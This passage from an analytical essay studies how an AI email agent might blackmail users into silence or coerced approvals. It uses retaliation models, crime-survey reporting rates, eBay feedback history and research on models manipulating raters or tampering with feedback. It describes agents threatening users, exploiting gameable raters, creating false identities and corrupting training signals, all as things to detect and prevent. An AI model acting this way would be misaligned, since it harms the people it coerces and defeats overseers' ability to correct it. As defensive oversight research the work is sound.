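For instance, the company might raise unprompted checks from 5 to 10 percent and investigations of complaints from 25 to 50 percent. If complaints then fall from 30 to 18 percent of users, at least 12 percent of agents have stopped misbehaving. So at least 12 percent misbehaved before, and at most 88 percent do now. These bounds are loose, but they hold however honest the users are. If complaints don't change, the company learns nothing. The groups under the two policies must also be similar, which the company can arrange, for example, by assigning offices at random.

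This method also relies on agents adjusting to the new policy. Chassang and Padró i Miquel describe two other tests for the period before they do, when only the users have responded:

- The company raises *s*₀ and leaves *s*₁ alone. If nobody complains maliciously, any rise in complaints is a minimum estimate of the misbehaviour that had gone unreported. A rise from 2 to 9 percent would mean that at least 7 percent of agents had been misbehaving without a complaint.
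- The company raises *s*₁ and leaves *s*₀ alone. If investigations don't leak who reported, any rise in complaints is a minimum estimate of the share of users who would benefit from an investigation of an innocent agent.

The first is especially useful for measuring coercion, because it estimates the cases missing from the complaint record. But the company would have to tell its users about the extra checks, and an email agent might read the announcement.

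They advise lowering the ratio until people start to complain, then raising both investigation rates in proportion until complaints fall to an acceptable level. A company that follows this advice should expect complaints to rise at first and not treat the rise as a failure.

### False complaints and the cost to the innocent

Plausible deniability also protects people who lie. A user might want her company to investigate a well-behaved agent because she dislikes it or hopes to have it removed. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call such a person a malicious monitor. When there are many malicious monitors, complaints can outnumber cases of misbehaviour, and even an honest agent may have a reason to threaten them.

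Unprompted checks can also backfire if they harm honest agents. One of the paper's examples keeps the earlier payoffs, but an investigation now reduces an honest agent's payoff by 4.5. Suppose the company investigates 60 percent of complaints. An agent that misbehaves and lets the manager report it expects a payoff of 5 − 6 = −1. If the company also makes unprompted checks in 10 percent of cases, an honest agent expects −0.45, so honesty is better. If the company raises the checks to 30 percent, an honest agent expects −1.35 and would do better by misbehaving. The additional checks affect only honest agents, because the company was already investigating the others after complaints.

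The record can be badly misleading when this effect is combined with malicious complaints. In another of the paper's examples, a policy change reduces complaints from 70 to 30 percent while misbehaviour rises from zero to 30 percent. The bounds above do not apply to this change because it raises unprompted checks without raising both rates in proportion.

It is unclear whether an honest AI agent loses anything from an investigation in this sense, but its user may well. Someone checking the manager's agent might open the letters about her illness. In the model, a person who loses from an investigation, even a justified one, may stay silent without any threat. The manager would find the check easier to accept if the investigator started with the agent's own messages and opened other mail only if those gave cause for concern.

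### Why more accusers may not help

Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that their main results still hold when several people witness the same misbehaviour. If the company investigates only after complaints, the agent can silence everyone with threats that it never has to carry out. Waiting until several people complain therefore does not solve the problem, even if a coercer would then have to silence more of them.

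Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, study a different case, in which each witness sees a separate offence. Adding up accusations seems sensible here. If a defendant is 80 percent likely to have committed each of two independent offences, he is 96 percent likely to have committed at least one. A court that requires 90 percent certainty would acquit him if it judged each charge separately, but convict him if it judged whether he had committed at least one of the offences.

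Both offenders and witnesses respond to the rule. In the model, a witness who accuses someone faces retaliation or stigma, and suffers more if the accused goes free. Pei and Strulovici show that when the court combines the charges and the punishment is severe, it convicts only if both witnesses accuse. An offender who knows this commits at most one of the two offences. A witness who sees an offence therefore infers that the other witness probably saw nothing and won't back her up, which makes her less willing to speak. A witness who saw nothing thinks it more likely that the other one saw an offence, so a false accusation seems safer. This makes accusations less informative and offences more common.

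In the 2020 model, the reports taken together become less informative as the number of witnesses grows. In *When to Convict Defendants Facing Multiple Accusations?*, Pei and Strulovici (2024) prove that with three or more witnesses and a severe enough punishment, the court convicts only if every witness accuses. If the court instead judges each charge separately, the chance of conviction rises in proportion to the number of accusations. Each witness's report then counts whether or not the others speak, and reports stay informative.

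Pei and Strulovici (2021), in a revised version of *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, look for the rule that minimises offences while limiting the share of convictions that are wrongful. They find that requiring two accusers is still better when false accusations are likely or the limit is strict, but that treating accusations separately is better when few witnesses would lie and the limit is fairly loose.

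This is a reason to be wary of applying a rule such as "suspend the agent after three complaints" to AI agents. An agent that knew the rule could threaten only two users, and each would expect a complaint to achieve nothing. But copies of the same model may well behave alike in similar offices, so a user whose agent threatens her could reasonably expect that others have been threatened too. How much the problem matters for AI depends on whether agents choose their victims with the rule in mind, which cannot be determined from these theoretical models. A company can also open an investigation after a single complaint and require corroboration only before withdrawing the agent, because an investigation does far less harm than a conviction.

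### How well the model fits an AI agent

Chassang and Padró i Miquel designed the model for people, so applying it to AI systems requires some inference. The two assumptions that matter most are that the agent loses something by retaliating and that the agent sees the investigation but not the report.

A corrupt official who harasses a subordinate spends time on it and risks further trouble, but an email agent can send a folder of letters in seconds. Retaliation might still have drawbacks for the agent, because the message would be evidence against it and it can't threaten to reveal letters it has already sent. But if those drawbacks are small, the agent belongs in the lower rows of the table, where the company must check a large share of all cases. Making retaliation harder may take less work than checking so many cases. For example, the company could hold the agent's messages to new recipients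 until a person has reviewed them, and tell the manager that it does so.

The second assumption fails if the agent reads the complaint, as it could if the manager complained by email. The agent can then threaten to retaliate if she complains and not otherwise. She stays silent, so the agent never has to retaliate, even when the company makes an unprompted check. In the worked example, the company would again need to check half of all cases, even with retaliation at 20*r*. The general version of the model allows information to leak to the agent, but only once an investigation has begun. A company should therefore give people a reporting channel that the agent can't read before relying on unprompted checks to protect them.

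The model also assumes that everyone knows the investigation rates and that the agent weighs its expected losses. If the manager doesn't know that her company makes unprompted checks, they give her no sense of deniability. If an AI agent makes threats without regard to the chance of an investigation, checks can catch it but won't deter it. The blackmail experiments don't settle whether agents behave this way, since they mainly varied the agent's motives rather than the chance of an investigation. If the agent can bluff convincingly, it doesn't have to retaliate after an unprompted check, so making threats leaves it no worse off than if retaliating did it no harm.

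An agent that serves hundreds of offices can write a separate threat for each user with little effort, whereas a human extortionist has to find and study each victim. But each additional threat is another one that a random check could find. If an agent threatened 500 users and each case independently had a 1 percent chance of being checked, the company would have over a 99 percent chance of checking at least one. This would protect the other 499 users only if the check detected the threat and the company then examined the agent in every office.

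## How much extortion goes unreported among humans

For extortion by humans, crime surveys give some idea of *q*, the share of threatened people who report. Respondents say which crimes they have suffered and whether they reported them, so the surveys can include cases missing from official records.

Mexico's national statistics institute, INEGI, has run such a survey of households every year since 2011. The edition published in September 2026 covers crimes in 2025. In a newspaper column on the results, *Una fotografía de la inseguridad en México*, Zuckermann (2026) gives a hidden share of 97.5 percent for extortion and 98.2 percent for kidnapping, but 33.8 percent for theft of a whole car.

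The survey doesn't support the conclusion that threats silence 97.5 percent of extortion victims, partly because of how INEGI defines "hidden" and "extortion", and partly because of the reasons victims give for not reporting.

### The household survey

According to ABC Color's *Solo uno de cada 100 delitos en México tuvo una resolución positiva* (2026), INEGI drew a sample of 102,032 dwellings across Mexico and surveyed it between February and April 2026. The previous edition was almost the same size, and its results, reported in INEGI's *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización y Percepción sobre Seguridad Pública (ENVIPE)* (2025), were very similar.

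| Crime | Hidden share, 2024 | Hidden share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidnapping | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Extortion | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Theft of a whole car | 35.7% | 33.8% |
| All crimes in the survey | 93.2% | 93.4% |

Extortion made up 19.8 percent of the estimated 33.8 million crimes in 2025, or about 6.7 million cases. El Financiero (2026) reports that the rate rose 14.4 percent in a year, from 5,971 to 6,831 cases per 100,000 inhabitants.

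An official who looked only at investigations would have missed that rise. Applying the hidden shares to these rates gives about 179 investigated cases per 100,000 inhabitants in 2024 and 171 in 2025, a fall of about 5 percent. Sampling error could explain a fall this small.

### Hidden cases that somebody reported

INEGI counts a crime as hidden if nobody reported it to a prosecutor, or if somebody did but the prosecutor opened no investigation. According to INEGI's presentation of the earlier results, *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización y Percepción sobre Seguridad Pública 2025 (ENVIPE)* (2025), victims did not report 90.4 percent of crimes in 2024. Prosecutors opened no investigation into another 2.8 percent that were reported, so 93.2 percent of crimes were hidden.

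Victims must therefore have reported more than 2.5 percent of extortion cases. In 2024, prosecutors opened investigations after 70.5 percent of all complaints. If the same rate applied to extortion in 2025, victims reported about 3.5 percent of cases.

The true reporting rate for extortion could be higher, but not much higher. Victims reported 9 percent of all crimes in 2025 and prosecutors investigated 6.6 percent, so uninvestigated complaints amounted to 2.4 percent of all crimes. Extortion was about a fifth of all crime, so even if all of those complaints concerned extortion, they would raise its reporting rate by about 12 percentage points, to about 15 percent.

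Even this covers only complaints to a prosecutor. The questionnaire for INEGI's *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización* (2025) covers reports to the police, the National Guard or an emergency line separately. Someone who phoned the police about a threat but never went to the prosecutor's office would still be part of the hidden share.

Many people do use those other channels. The security ministry of the State of Mexico, which surrounds much of Mexico City, handled 1,076 complaints of telephone extortion in 25 days of December 2025. Unomásuno's *Extorsión* (2026) reports that a federal strategy against extortion received 6,569 reports of possible cases nationwide in the first half of 2026, or about 1,100 a month. The federal figure is far below the national total, since one state alone handled nearly as many complaints in less than a month.

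Companies can make the same mistake with AI incidents. A threatened employee might mention a strange message to a colleague in IT but never fill in the incident form. If the company counts only forms, its records will omit the incident even though someone in IT heard about the message.

### Failed attempts

The questionnaire defines extortion as threats, pressure or deception used to demand money or goods, or to make a person do something or stop doing it. This definition is broader than the American statute in *Sekhar* and would cover a demand for an approval or for silence. It also covers a demand even if the person refuses it. Someone who gets a threatening call from a stranger and hangs up counts as a victim of extortion in the survey, even though most philosophers would say that nobody has coerced her.

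Attempts like this are probably common, because much extortion in Mexico happens by telephone. INEGI also surveys businesses, and its latest results, published in November 2026, include an estimated 787,000 extortions of businesses in 2025, according to La Razón. Of these, 716,000, or 91 percent, took place by telephone. Extortionists made contact in person in 7.1 percent of cases, or about 56,000, and electronically in 3.4 percent.

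A survey by Coparmex, a Mexican employers' confederation, found a lower share of telephone extortion than INEGI did. El Cronista's *Auxilio, la extorsión tiene de rodillas a las empresas* reports that 17.3 percent of firms had suffered extortion, and that 68.8 percent of those firms described it as telephone extortion. The others reported different kinds, including demands for regular payments for permission to operate. Part of the difference may arise because INEGI's percentage is a share of incidents and Coparmex's is a share of firms. A shop that receives ten calls adds ten cases to INEGI's count but one firm to Coparmex's.

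Neither the telephone share nor the hidden share measures how many attempts succeeded. The State of Mexico's security ministry says its advice prevented 84 percent of the payments demanded in the telephone extortion and fraud cases it handled that December. This is the ministry's assessment of its own work, and it covers only people who asked for help, many of them presumably before paying. Victims who had already paid and wanted to forget it would have had less reason to call.

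An average over serious and trivial cases can therefore be a poor guide to the serious ones, which matter most to an overseer. Suppose that nine in ten extortions are calls that the victim ignores and one in ten is a threat that she believes. If prosecutors investigate 2.5 percent of all extortions, they could be investigating 2 percent of the ignored calls and 7 percent of the believed threats, or 2.8 percent of the ignored calls and none of the believed threats.

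INEGI's business survey does not remove this difficulty. Businesses reported 9.9 percent of all crimes against them, and 8.2 percent of the crimes led to an investigation. The hidden share is the remaining 91.8 percent, which includes crimes that were reported but not investigated. El Financiero's *México pierde 115 mil 100 mdp en inversiones por inseguridad* (2026) describes that 91.8 percent as crimes that nobody reported, a common confusion. La Razón adds that the hidden share was 93 percent for the smallest businesses but about 70 percent for large companies. Large companies may have staff who file complaints, or may suffer different crimes. These figures cover all crimes against businesses, so they can't show how often large companies report extortion.

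### The reasons victims give

Mexicans who stay silent cite wasted time more often than fear. In the 2026 household survey, 35.8 percent of the answers were that reporting would waste time, and 13.0 percent were distrust of the authorities. In the 2025 presentation, 7.5 percent of women and 4.5 percent of men gave fear of the offender as their main reason. Another 1.1 percent of women and 0.5 percent of men named fear of extortion. This seems to mean fear that officials would extort the person reporting, because INEGI lists it among the reasons for which the authorities are responsible.

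People who expect reporting a crime to be a waste of time have good reason to. Only 1.1 percent of all crimes in 2025 ended in a result that INEGI counts as positive, such as the return of stolen goods or a suspect brought before a judge. Even when prosecutors opened an investigation, victims said in 38.1 percent of cases that nothing had happened. The whistleblowers discussed earlier also doubted that anyone would act.

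The hidden share of fraud was 96.5 percent, one point below that of extortion, although fraudsters usually rely on the victim's trust rather than threats. A hidden share this high can evidently arise without threats, when victims have little hope of a result and the procedure is tedious. The low figure for car theft supports this explanation, because car owners have something to gain from a complaint. The questionnaire lists insurance and recovering one's property among the possible reasons for reporting. By contrast, a person who has refused to pay a telephone extortionist has lost nothing that a prosecutor could return.

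Still, these answers probably understate fear among victims of extortion. They cover every crime in the survey, including bank fraud and the theft of car parts, where the victim may never meet the offender. Respondents can also give only one main reason for not reporting. Someone who believes that the police would pass her name to a gang could answer "distrust of the authorities" even though she fears the gang.

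Langton, Berzofsky and colleagues (2012) used the US National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks people about crimes whether or not they told the police. Between 2006 and 2010, victims did not report 52 percent of violent crimes to the police. In 13 percent of those unreported cases, the most important reason was fear of reprisal or of getting the offender into trouble. More often, victims had dealt with the matter in another way (34 percent) or didn't think it was important enough to report (18 percent).

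The proportion was much higher when the offender was close to the victim or had injured her badly. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it, and shows the share of all such crimes that went unreported mainly for this reason.

| Violent crimes, 2006–2010 | Not reported to police | Of those, fear of reprisal or of getting offender in trouble | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
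| All | 52% | 13% | 7% |
| By a stranger | 51% | 6% | 3% |
| By an intimate partner | 46% | 38% | 17% |
| Without injury | 56% | 9% | 5% |
| With serious injury | 29% | 50% | about 15% |
| At work | 56% | 4% | 2% |
| At home | 42% | 27% | 11% |

Fear kept about three times as many victims of serious injury silent as victims without an injury, even though seriously injured victims reported more often than others. A more serious harm gives a person both a stronger reason to report and more to fear from the offender, so the effect of fear can't be judged from the overall reporting rate.

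The category in these figures combines people who feared for themselves with people who wanted to protect the offender, and the second motive may be common when the offender is a partner or relative. The data are more than fifteen years old and cover rape, robbery and assault but not blackmail. The figure for crimes at work is low partly because 47 percent of those who didn't go to the police had dealt with the crime another way, such as by telling a manager. Surveys of workplace harassment, which ask about reports to an employer, would be a closer parallel for an office agent.

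### Victims who don't tell the survey either

A crime survey can count extortion that victims never reported to prosecutors, but only if they disclose it to the interviewer. INEGI promises respondents confidentiality, and Mexican law obliges them to answer truthfully. Still, a shopkeeper who pays a gang every week may not trust the interviewer, and has more to lose by trusting the wrong person than by falsely answering "no".

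Victims' silence in surveys affects the estimated number of extortions far more than the estimated share that stays hidden. Suppose a survey finds 1,000 extortions, of which 25 led to an investigation and 975 did not. If every victim whose case was investigated told the interviewer but only half of the others did, the real total was 1,975, of which 1,950 were hidden. The hidden share would rise only from 97.5 to 98.7 percent, while the number of cases would almost double. An overseer who relied on the survey would therefore greatly underestimate how often people are threatened.

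Sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim or uses threats to demand sexual acts, resembles the case of the manager and her letters more than a ransom call does. To report it, the victim has to tell a stranger about what she wants to keep private. The Mexican questionnaire has no separate code for sextortion, and shame is not among its listed reasons for not reporting. A victim who was ashamed would have to choose "other" or a listed reason such as lack of evidence. The nearest crime for which INEGI gives a figure is sexual harassment and intimidation, with a hidden share of 98.1 percent in 2024. That category also includes groping and indecent exposure, so the figure can't show how much of the silence is due to threats of exposure.

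In a ransomware attack on a company, criminals lock or steal its data and demand payment to restore it or keep it private. The company may prefer to pay quietly if it fears losing customers or having to explain its poor security. The managers and lawyers who decide whether to report the attack may be under no personal threat. If an AI agent threatened an employee and her employer found out, the employer might decide against telling the developer or the public for similar reasons. A safe channel for employees to report threats would not stop the employer from staying quiet.

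Researchers can use payment records to count some of these cases without asking the victim. If a distributor pays gangs to let its lorries through, its accounts may record the date, place and amount of each payment. A researcher who obtains those accounts can count payments that nobody reported to the police and see whether they rise or fall. Many cryptocurrencies also keep a public ledger of every transfer. An analyst who knows that an address belongs to a ransomware group can add up what it has received, including from companies that have never admitted paying.

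Both methods have gaps. A company's accounts show only what it chose to record, and somebody in the company has to release them. An analyst usually has to learn from a victim, an informant or an investigator which addresses belong to the criminals, so finding many unreported payments may still depend on one person's report. Neither method finds victims who refused to pay or demands for something other than money.

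### What silence proves at these rates

We can use these rates in the earlier calculation about complaints. Suppose an agent has 10,000 users, and the overseer initially estimates a 1 percent chance that any given user has been coerced. If that estimate is right, about 100 users have received a threat. We again assume that nobody complains falsely.

If 100 of 10,000 users are threatened and 60 percent of them report it, 40 remain among the 9,940 users who stay silent. The chance that any one silent user is under threat is then 40/9,940, or 0.40 percent. If only 2.5 percent report, on average 97.5 threatened users remain among 9,997.5 silent ones, and the chance is 0.975 percent. A user's silence therefore lowers the overseer's initial estimate of 1 percent by more than half in the first case, but by only one fortieth in the second.

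Uncertainty about how many Mexican victims report extortion makes little difference to this result. At a reporting rate of 3.5 percent, the chance would be 0.965 percent, and at 15 percent, the generous upper estimate, it would be 0.85 percent. In all three cases, an overseer should be almost as worried about a silent user as about one whose complaints nobody has checked.

Silence from a whole organisation is more informative, but it is still weak evidence if few victims report. If threatened users decide independently whether to report, and 60 percent of them do, four threats are enough to give a better than 95 percent chance of at least one complaint. At a reporting rate of 2.5 percent, it would take 119. A company with no complaints could therefore be fairly confident that its agents had threatened fewer than four people at the higher rate, but only that they had threatened fewer than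 119 at the lower rate.

The overseer also has trouble estimating the number of victims when a few complaints do arrive. Three complaints suggest about five threatened users if 60 percent of victims report, but 120 if 2.5 percent do. At 3.5 percent, the estimate falls to 86. When so few victims report, a company needs to know the reporting rate to within a percentage point or two to make a useful estimate of the total from a handful of complaints.

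### Which features carry over to AI agents

The 2.5 percent figure shows that reporting rates can be this low for a common crime, and that an overseer needs evidence before assuming anything much higher. It is not a good estimate of *q* for AI systems, because it is the investigation rate for a mixture of serious threats and failed telephone calls in a country where few complaints lead to a result.

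Several causes of the low rate could also apply in an office. Employees may expect reporting to the IT department to waste their time, particularly if earlier complaints about the software produced no result. Many will ignore a clumsy threat and see no point in reporting it. A company can address both problems by making reports quick and telling people what came of them, but these measures would do little to encourage reports from someone who believes the threat.

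An email agent also has an advantage over most telephone extortionists. A caller who dials at random has to guess what will frighten the person who answers, but the agent has read the manager's letters and can quote them, so she has much less reason to think it is bluffing. It also remains in her inbox after she refuses. In this respect it is more like the offenders in the American survey who were close to their victims than like the strangers, although few people are likely to protect an agent out of affection. If the comparison holds, fear would explain more of the silence about AI agents than it does in the Mexican averages.

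Extortion by an AI agent is less likely than extortion by a human to leave a financial trail. Human extortionists usually want payment, so accounts and public ledgers can expose them. An agent may instead use extortion to get an approval, gain wider access or avoid being replaced, none of which has to involve a payment. Financial warning signs will reveal only the cases in which the agent has money sent somewhere.

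The company, however, can read its agent's messages, restrict what it sends and switch it off, which are powers no police force has over a gang. A Mexican shopkeeper who reports a gang has to live with its remaining members, whereas the manager's company could in principle remove the whole threat within minutes of learning about it, provided the agent has not copied the letters elsewhere or arranged for their release. The manager would therefore have a better reason to report than most victims of human extortion, but only if she knew this before the threat arrived.

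## Checking feedback based on human approval

A coerced approval can do more damage than a missing complaint, because a developer who trains on it may teach the agent to threaten people again.

### How ratings train a model

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the common method for training language models. Developers first train a model on a large body of text. They then ask people to judge its answers, and train a second model, the preference model, to predict those judgements. The preference model scores new answers, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that score well. Developers now also use artificial examples that follow a constitution or similar document, but human feedback remains central.

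Often a rater compares two answers and picks the better one. A standard preference model gives the answers scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, and predicts that a share 1/(1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁)) of raters will pick the first. If 95 percent of raters pick it, the best-fitting scores differ by about 2.9. Other methods learn from single ratings, such as a thumbs up or down, which ordinary users give for free.

The developer can train on the manager's sign-offs only if it collects them. If it doesn't, a coerced sign-off allows a harmful action but does not change the model.

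### What a coerced rating teaches

Suppose raters compare an answer that contains a threat with a harmless one. Raters who feel free to choose pick the threatening answer 5 percent of the time, perhaps through carelessness. The threat sways a share *t* of all raters, who then always pick the threatening answer. Its share of the votes is

*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*) = 0.05 + 0.95*t*,

which is a majority once *t* exceeds 0.45/0.95, or about 47 percent. These figures are only illustrative, since the true shares would depend on the raters and the threat.

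The threat does damage even when it sways well under 47 percent of raters. If it sways 20 percent, the threatening answer gets 24 percent of the votes and trails by 1.2 points instead of 2.9. It could close that smaller gap by pleasing raters in some other way, such as finishing a task faster. If the threat sways 60 percent, the threatening answer leads by 0.5 points. The preference model then scores the harmful answer as the better one, and training makes the threat more likely.

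What the agent learns depends on what the rating covers. If the developer applies the manager's approval to the whole exchange, training reinforces both the threat and the payment she approved. If the developer applies it only to the payment, the agent still learns something false, that she welcomes such payments, but training doesn't directly reinforce the threat.

Training on human approval can only strengthen what a model already does at least sometimes. A model that never threatens anyone won't receive coerced ratings, so the perfect scores of recent Claude models on the blackmail test are reassuring here too. But a model might start with pressure much milder than blackmail.

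### Who is easy to threaten

To coerce a rater, a system needs leverage, meaning something it could do that the rater fears. It also needs enough contact to make the threat and later carry it out, and a way to learn the rating. Because a bluff can also coerce, the rater only has to believe that the system has all three.

| Set-up | Leverage | Continued contact | Knowledge of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
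| Paid rater comparing short texts offline | Almost none | None | None |
| Paid rater chatting with the model | Whatever the rater reveals | For the session | Only if the rater reveals it |
| User with a long relationship with an assistant | Secrets, emotional dependence | Yes | Usually only if the user reveals it |
| Manager approving an agent's actions | Her private mail | Yes | Yes |
| Two managers whose mail the same agent reads | Both people's mail | Yes | Yes, if the request goes through |

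A paid rater who reads two short texts offline is hard to threaten. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only use tactics that work on annotators in general. They note an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, since these annotators may reveal details about their lives.

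A user who has confided in an assistant for months is more exposed to coercion. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. Some users also became distressed at the prospect of losing the assistant. An assistant could exploit that attachment by threatening to end the relationship, which doesn't require access to email. But a chatbot that can't contact outsiders can't reveal secrets to them, and it doesn't normally see whether the user has pressed thumbs up.

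The manager's position is worse because the agent has to be told whether she approved its request before it can act, so no design can withhold her answer from it.

### Sign-off by two people

A company might therefore require a second signature. How much this helps depends on whether the agent can threaten the second person too. Suppose it threatens both approvers, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing. The request goes through 81 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent with only one approver. If each has a 60 percent chance of refusing, the rate falls from 40 to 16 percent. A second signature helps most where people tend to resist threats.

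Even this works only if the approvers decide independently. An agent could show the second approver the first one's signature as a sign that all is well. If both have orders to keep quiet, neither will learn that the other is under threat.

The second approver should therefore be someone whose mail the agent can't read and whose name it doesn't know. A company could draw that person at random from a pool. If the agent has leverage over two people in a pool of 20, each draw has a 10 percent chance of picking one of them. But if every refusal leads to a new draw, the chance rises to 65 percent over ten draws, so a resubmitted request should go back to the person who refused it. The company must also check that its approvers are real people, because an agent in the AISI test created false identities to support its own code.

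All this takes time, and someone who doesn't know the manager's work is less able to tell reasonable requests from odd ones. A company might require the second signature only for payments above a certain amount and for requests that expand the agent's access.

### eBay's ratings before and after retaliation

Nobody has yet measured how threats from an AI system affect ratings, but eBay offers a large human example. Buyers and sellers there rated each other publicly after a sale, so a seller could retaliate against a bad rating by giving the buyer one. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) found that ratings for sales from the first half of 1999 were almost always positive. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite the study's figure as 99.1 percent and say that threats of retaliation had made the ratings essentially uninformative.

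That goes too far. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that a seller's past ratings still gave some indication of future performance. They also suggest more innocent reasons for the high figure, since most people dislike giving negative feedback and exchanging good ratings can be a courtesy. Many buyers were presumably also satisfied. We can't tell from the 99.1 percent rate how many positive ratings came from fear.

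*Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) provides more direct evidence from sales of electronics. When a buyer rated first and gave a bad (negative or neutral) rating, the seller gave a bad rating in return 37 percent of the time. After a positive rating, the seller gave a bad one 0.04 percent of the time. When sellers rated first in sales that the buyer later rated badly, they gave the buyer a bad rating only 8 percent of the time. The difference between 37 and 8 percent suggests that much of the 37 percent was retaliation, though some buyers may have deserved their bad ratings, for instance by not paying.

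In May 2007 eBay added detailed ratings, which sellers could see only as an average over the past 12 months. Retaliation continued because the older ratings remained in use and sellers could still trace them. In May 2008 eBay barred sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings. Barshay (2008), in *eBay changes its feedback rules*, quoted the head of a large shoe seller as saying that buyers had been giving rosy feedback or none at all.

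Hui and colleagues found that buyers complained less once they could do so safely. Negative ratings fell by 50 percent, low detailed ratings by 19 percent and disputes by 17 percent. They attribute 49 to 77 percent of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or selling less, and the rest to better service from those who stayed. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) also found that buyers became more satisfied, but they saw no change in how many sellers left, so they credit greater effort by sellers. Hui and colleagues object that that study had followed its sellers for more than a year before the change, and that established sellers are less likely to leave.

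Either way, service seems to have improved. The detailed ratings are the best evidence. Sellers couldn't trace them to individual buyers before or after the ban, so a change in buyers' fear is unlikely to explain why these ratings improved. The percentages are still before-and-after comparisons, and eBay also shortened the period for leaving feedback from 90 to 60 days around the same time.

This result is a reason for overseers not to judge a safer rating system by how many bad ratings it collects, because a fall in bad ratings can mean that conduct has improved, as in the retaliation model. Sellers' conduct on eBay may have improved quickly because they had known about the ban since January.

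Retaliation on eBay also required little contact between buyer and seller. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that 89 percent of buyer–seller pairs traded only once in five months, but a seller could still hurt a buyer afterward with one bad public rating. That penalty is far milder than the release of medical letters, and the seller did not need to demand silence. The eBay studies support the claim that fear of retaliation can distort ratings, but we can't use them to estimate how many people would approve an AI agent's requests under blackmail.

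### When a model can pick its targets

The 47 percent threshold applies to a model that has to treat all raters alike, but one that can identify which raters will give in doesn't need a majority.

Williams and colleagues showed this in 2024 with simulated users. In each round, a model held conversations, a second language model gave the users' thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the first model on those ratings. In one set, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges such as taking drugs. Some users, whom the researchers called gameable, gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged their urges. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' urges while still giving the others sensible advice.

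Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the change. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same on them as the original. A developer who looked only at average approval and those test results would have seen nothing wrong. If a model learned to threaten only people who give in, its average ratings could be just as good.

The experiment shows that training on ratings can teach a model to pick out a small susceptible group from clues in the conversation. This took only a few rounds, even though the model had already had safety training and rarely misbehaved at the start. The experiment doesn't show that the same would happen with threats, since the models learned to encourage, flatter and lie. Language models played the users, and the main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is small and old by current standards, although larger models of up to 27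 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

### How real users rate harmful conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI classifiers so that researchers didn't have to read the conversations. The classifiers looked for what the researchers call disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs or with value judgements that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their own values. The most common severe form was potential distortion of beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations.

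They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The pattern was different where the transcript contained signs that harm had actually occurred:

- When users had adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average, probably because they hadn't noticed.
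- When users had acted against their values or accepted judgements that weren't their own, ratings were well below average. These transcripts often included expressions of regret, such as a user saying of a message the AI had drafted, "it wasn't me".

The regretful users are the better comparison for coercion, because a threatened person also knows that something has gone wrong. These users recognised the harm and rated the conversation poorly, so the feedback worked. A threat would remove this correction, because the manager would recognise the harm but still have to press "approve".

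This comparison is an inference, because the study had no category for threats by the assistant and measured only what users did freely. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. The data come from one company's product.

The study also tested whether a preference model would favour disempowering replies, as users seemed to. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard preference model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general, so the preference model neither favoured disempowering replies nor selected against them. Its training to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers may have offset some of the effect of raw user ratings. However, the prompts were artificial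 and the automated grader was inconsistent.

### Hiding ratings from the agent

If the agent never learns how the manager rated it, it can't punish her for a bad rating. One way to hide individual ratings is to reveal only their average, as eBay does with its detailed ratings. One rating of 1 among ninety-nine 5s lowers the average to 4.96, a change too small to identify who gave it. But if the manager is the agent's only user, the average reveals her rating.

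Hiding a user's ratings from the agent makes it slower to adapt to what she wants. This also fails if the agent can see her screen, or if the developer adjusts a separate copy of the model for each user, because a sudden change in the copy's behaviour could reveal her rating to it. The method also depends on the user believing that her rating is hidden.

*Engineering Trust* (2012) compares eBay's detailed ratings with blind feedback, another proposal in which neither side sees the other's rating before giving its own. Airbnb uses a version of this. It works when the only feared retaliation is a bad rating in return, because the seller learns what the buyer wrote too late to give one. An agent that holds someone's letters can retaliate after the ratings appear, so ratings of it would have to stay hidden permanently.

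### Separating approval from the action

Another approach changes which action the person rates. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, the agent uses its current policy (its rule for choosing actions) to pick two actions independently at each step. It carries out one and asks the person to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. An action that corrupts the feedback therefore has no special influence over its own rating.

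Suppose the manager's honest scores would be 8 for asking the finance department and 1 for threatening her, and that a threat makes her add 10 to every score she gives. If she always rates what the agent has just done, asking gets 8 and threatening gets 11, so the agent learns to threaten. With separate approval, if the agent threatens her half the time, her scores average 13 for asking and 6 for threatening. Asking keeps the 7-point lead it would have without threats.

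The paper proves that this works if the corruption adds the same amount to every score. It also reports a test in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and could inflate their feedback by moving the blocks that stored it. An agent trained with standard reinforcement learning tampered in 78 percent of episodes. An agent that learned from approval of its own actions tampered in 18 percent, and one with separate approval in 6 percent, the same rate as an agent whose feedback was out of its reach. A program supplied the approvals, so the experiment didn't test whether frightened people would answer as the theory requires.

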